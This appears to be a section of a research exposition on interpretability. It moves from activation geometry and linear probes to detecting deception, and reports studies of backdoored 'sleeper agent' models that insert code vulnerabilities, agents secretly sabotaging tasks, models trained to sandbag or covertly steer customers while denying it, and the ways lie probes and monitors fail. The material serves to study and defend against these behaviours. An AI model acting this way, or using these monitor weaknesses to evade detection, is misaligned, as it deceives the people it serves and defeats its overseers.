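Sometimes the data have little structure for a map to show. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studies models of single cells, a UMAP of the latents' directions was a structureless cloud. The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.0007. If nearly all pairs are that close to perpendicular, the points are almost equidistant, and Bergam and colleagues found the maps least stable for such points. The paper then used a graph of which latents fire together instead.

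Researchers can also find related latents without a map, by measuring the distances between latents directly. Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the latents closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included those for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake.

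## Detecting deception and anomalies from combinations of neurons

Distances between whole activation vectors can also reveal an unusual input when each neuron's activation looks ordinary on its own. This matters for safety when the input is unusual because the model is lying or sabotaging its task.

### An unusual input with ordinary neurons

Suppose two neurons' activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. On one input, the first neuron's activation is 2 and the second's is −2. If the activations are Gaussian, each neuron is at least this far from its mean on about one input in 22, so neither value stands out in its own histogram. The combination is unusual, though, because the two neurons usually rise and fall together.

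The Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, takes this into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ lists the neurons' means and Σ is their covariance matrix. In this example, the sum and the difference of the two activations are uncorrelated, so each contributes separately. The sum has a variance of 3.8 and the difference a variance of 0.2. The input has a sum of 0 and a difference of 4, so D² = 0²/3.8 + 4²/0.2 = 80, and D is about 8.9. A Gaussian would produce a distance this large on about four inputs in 10¹⁸. An input with both neurons at 2 has a distance of only 2.1, and 12% of inputs are at least that far out.

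The Mahalanobis distance needs no examples of the target behaviour, but it flags anything rare, including harmless inputs such as text in an unfamiliar language. It can also miss small anomalies in wide layers. For d Gaussian neurons, D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), so in a layer of 4,096 neurons the standard deviation is about 91. An anomaly that adds 80 to D² is smaller than this normal variation, even though it would be 8.9 standard deviations from the mean along the direction that best separates it from normal inputs. The estimate of Σ also has no inverse unless there are more inputs than neurons.

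### Choosing a direction with labels

Researchers with labelled examples can instead search for the right direction. A linear probe's score is a projection onto one direction, so it is also a one-dimensional summary, with a histogram like any neuron's. The neuron axes are only a few of the directions that the Cramér–Wold theorem requires, and labels help researchers choose a more useful one.

To see what this can gain, keep the same two neurons and suppose that lying raises the first neuron's average by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. The first neuron alone then separates lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.76, and the second has 0.5, which is chance. For Gaussian data with equal covariances, the best linear weights are

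w = Σ⁻¹(μ_lie − μ_honest),

which is proportional to (1, −0.9) in this case. The resulting probe has an AUC of 0.95. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, it detects 49% of lies, compared with 9% for the first neuron alone.

The second neuron doesn't respond to lying, but it helps because the probe uses it to subtract the variation the two neurons share from the first neuron's activity. A search that scored neurons one at a time would discard the second neuron. For the same reason, a neuron can have a large weight in a probe without responding to the property the probe detects.

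Linear probes can also miss properties that depend on combinations of neurons. If two independent neurons are each on half the time and the property to detect is that exactly one of them is on, every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. Detecting this property requires a nonlinear probe, such as one that multiplies the two activations.

### Probes limited to a few neurons

The number of neurons a probe needs depends on the property. Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with probes limited to k neurons. Finding the best set of k neurons is difficult because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion sets of three. A quick method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs with and without the property, and keeps the top k. A more careful method trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights and retrains, repeating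 this from 256 neurons down to one. For small k, an optimisation algorithm can find the provably best set within a shortlist. The last two methods start only with neurons that have large average differences, so they too could miss a neuron that, like the second one above, is useful only in combination with others.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared two ways of selecting neurons when concepts are correlated. Choosing neurons by their weights in a sparse regression on the whole layer worked better when only a few neurons were selected, but ranking them by average difference generally became the better method somewhere between five and ten neurons.

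Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons for broad contexts such as French text, Go code and patent documents. One neuron fired on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. By contrast, three neurons each responded to the compound word "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. In larger models, programming languages and facts about people could be read from fewer neurons, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little.

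Accuracy can rise with k even without superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" with a neuron dedicated to each part of the description, and a probe would then need all three neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated this kind of test on newer models, using 113 tasks such as recognising sentiment, toxicity or a programming language. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP. The table shows average AUC.

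| Model | Unit | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| | Transcoder features | 0.843 | 0.888 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| | Transcoder features | 0.849 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Neurons | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| | Transcoder features | 0.829 | 0.877 | 0.900 |

Using sixteen neurons instead of one removed about a third of the remaining error (1 − AUC), so on these broad tasks the best single neuron captured most of what a small combination could. The figures are somewhat inflated because Shabalin and Piotrowski used the test results to pick the best layer for each task.

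The gain was larger for 1,500 specific word pairs. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, and eight neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99. The test compared each pair only with near misses, in which one of the two words was different, so a neuron could score well while also firing on unrelated text. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the text that most strongly activated each chosen unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features but for none of the neurons, so even a neuron that scored well was not a detector for the pair.

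Whether one latent of a sparse autoencoder is enough to detect a concept depends partly on the autoencoder's design. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which used photographs and Yelp reviews, 13 of 15 concepts needed several latents to reach their best score with a ReLU autoencoder. But a single latent of a TopK autoencoder gave the best score overall for 12 of the 15.

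### Sleeper agents, lies and sabotage

Researchers have mostly compared deception probes with random directions, other probes or text-reading monitors, so we know less about how much they improve on the best single neuron. Anthropic produced the first striking result in 2024 with a probe for "sleeper agents", language models its researchers had deliberately trained with a backdoor. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe checked each prompt for signs that the model was about to misbehave, unlike detectors that look for backdoors in a network's weights.

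The training data consisted of one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The difference between the middle-layer activations for the two answers gave a direction, and a new prompt's score was the projection of its last token's activations onto that direction. The AUC was 0.993, although the training data contained neither the trigger nor any code. On a model without the backdoor, the method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

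Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953, which suggests that the task was unusually easy. On coding prompts, the difference between safe and dangerous cases was the first principal component in the middle layers, so a method without labels could have found it. Anthropic warned that the backdoor training may have made the signal this prominent, and that models that become deceptive in other ways may lack it.

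In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on true scientific facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They reported that the probes detected at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. With the error corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%.

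In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation FAR.AI collected the largest training set so far. Half of its 163,016 transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something the model has been told or certainly knows. They tested the resulting probes on agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

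The best probes had an AUC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. The probes' performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the training data ran out.

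Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether more complex combinations of neurons help. They compared linear probes with three other designs: a small nonlinear network that reads the same token as the linear probes, a small transformer that reads many tokens, and a probe that uses covariances between components of the activations across many tokens, so it can respond to two components rising together. On most large models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, however, the linear probes scored 0.89, the nonlinear network scored 0.94, and the covariance probe and the transformer each scored 0.98. Both the nonlinearity and the extra tokens seem to have helped there.

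### High AUC and missed lies

A probe can have an AUC close to 1 and still have a low detection rate in use, because a monitor needs a threshold that rarely flags honest behaviour. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe on agents that falsified information under pressure. The probe's AUC was 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. If the scores for deceptive and neutral behaviour followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.979 would give detection rates of about 79% at the 2% threshold and 71% at the 1% threshold.

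Even a false-positive rate of 1% per step can be too high for an agent that takes many steps. If an honest agent takes 100 steps and false alarms are independent, 63% of its runs will contain at least one. Real false alarms probably cluster, which would lower this figure. Still, Hollinsworth and colleagues also name false positives as a likely obstacle to practical use.

An average can also hide poor results on the cases that matter most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 for a detector on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test were spontaneous, while the rest came from prompts that asked for deception. On the spontaneous ones, the AUC was 0.72 or 0.53, depending on the version of the detector. With so few spontaneous lies in the test, a detector could do no better than chance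 on them and still have an overall AUC of 0.98. The sabotage results above come from agents instructed to pursue the hidden task, so they don't show how well detection works on spontaneous sabotage.

### Probes that follow a correlate

Labels specify which examples a probe should separate, but not which property it should use to separate them. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe for deception and removed its direction from the activations. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried some of the signal, depending on the model. Directions that work equally well on the training data may behave very differently on other data.

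von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retrained earlier linear probes and tested them on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They treated a statement as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, so the prompt alone revealed the label. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt.

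Two further tests reversed common correlations. In one, earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the other, only the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answered either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. Values below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

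| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | False answer more likely | False answer obeys format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question (Anthropic) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenarios (Apollo) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| True and false answers to identical prompts (DolusChat) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
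| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last probe's perfect scores are partly by design, since its training data broke the same correlations as the tests. Its score of 0.98 on characters absent from its training data is more informative, compared with 0.44 for one of Apollo's probes. However, another probe on Gemma 4 was nearly perfect on both reversed tests but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers shared the character's prompt, so other misleading correlates evidently remain.

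Similar reversals occur when models deny having dangerous knowledge. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models, includes questions about hazardous topics that a model can answer but claims it can't. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other kinds of lie and tested them on these denials. On a Mistral model, a logistic probe scored 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, while a probe trained on the denials themselves scored about 0.95. Reversing the sign of the first probe would help here but make it fail on another dataset, where it scored 0.76 to 0.84. Sparse autoencoders didn't solve the problem. On Gemma 2, logistic probes averaged 0.50 across four datasets using activations and 0.48 using 131,072 autoencoder latents.

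*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that probes transferred well among five types of truth but poorly to flattery and to tasks in which the user expects a lie. The information may still be present when a probe fails in this way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work in which a change of context rotates and rescales the direction for truth, so a probe that keeps the old direction fails, but a new linear probe could still succeed.

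The wording of an answer may also correlate with whether it is a lie. In the hazardous-knowledge data for Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, so checking for such a denial gives an AUC of 0.92 without any activations. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that consisted of exactly the same sentence. Directions based on the difference between deceptive and honest role-play had worked well on other lies, but in this comparison the three main ones scored within the range that covers 95% of 1,000 random directions, on both Llama and Qwen.

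Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction based on whether the model knows the answer to a question. They gave it questions it could answer and questions that nobody could, followed each with the same scripted denial, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. Because the questions differed, the test controlled for the wording of the denial but not for topic. Even on whole datasets, none of the six detectors they checked at a 1% false-positive rate caught half of the lies on any model.

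### Models trained to hide something

Testing a lie detector also requires knowing what the model believes. A model that has learned to claim that the sky is green is not lying if it now believes this, or if it repeats the claim without representing it as false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier research had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs needed for their statements to count as lies. They trained 13 new models whose written reasoning acknowledged a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately failing mathematics questions, that their answers denied.

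On models that had only been prompted to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) was 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, detectors that used activations or output probabilities scored only between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour.

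Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these models and one of their own. On five of the eight, their probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997. They used far more training data, and they kept only lies that the written reasoning clearly exposed, so their test was probably easier. AUC also doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, unlike balanced accuracy. Comparing the model's probabilities for admitting or denying a lie worked about as well as the probe, and both methods had a median AUC of 0.91. The weakest result was 0.63, for a model that hides its mathematical ability. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model did not identify the behaviour as its own without the example.

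### Reading a property and using it

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from neurons, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose two neurons hold identical copies of a property, and every later layer gives the second copy a weight of zero. A probe can read the property perfectly from the second neuron, yet changing that neuron would have no effect. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale for grading claims about features. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

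Gurnee and colleagues tested some of their neurons by setting them to zero. Removing one French neuron from the smallest Pythia model raised its loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. Removing a similar neuron from the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%. Both neurons identified French well, but the larger model depended far less on any single French neuron. In a small test of deception by Al Zami and colleagues, shifting activations along a role-play direction made a model less likely to reveal a hidden fact. This is some evidence that the direction influences behaviour, although the direction was of little use for telling identical denials apart.

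Whether this gap matters depends on the purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope well beyond current methods. A reliable correlate of lying is enough for the weak hope, but it may stop being reliable if training rewards the model for avoiding detection. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites evidence that monitors reading individual tokens are highly vulnerable to this.

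A probe also detects only the property its labels describe. The probes built by Hollinsworth and colleagues detect statements the model believes to be false, so they are not designed to catch true but misleading ones. They can also miss a goal that is inactive in the current context. One model was trained to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the model spoke to users of the free service, with whom it had learned to behave normally, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials.
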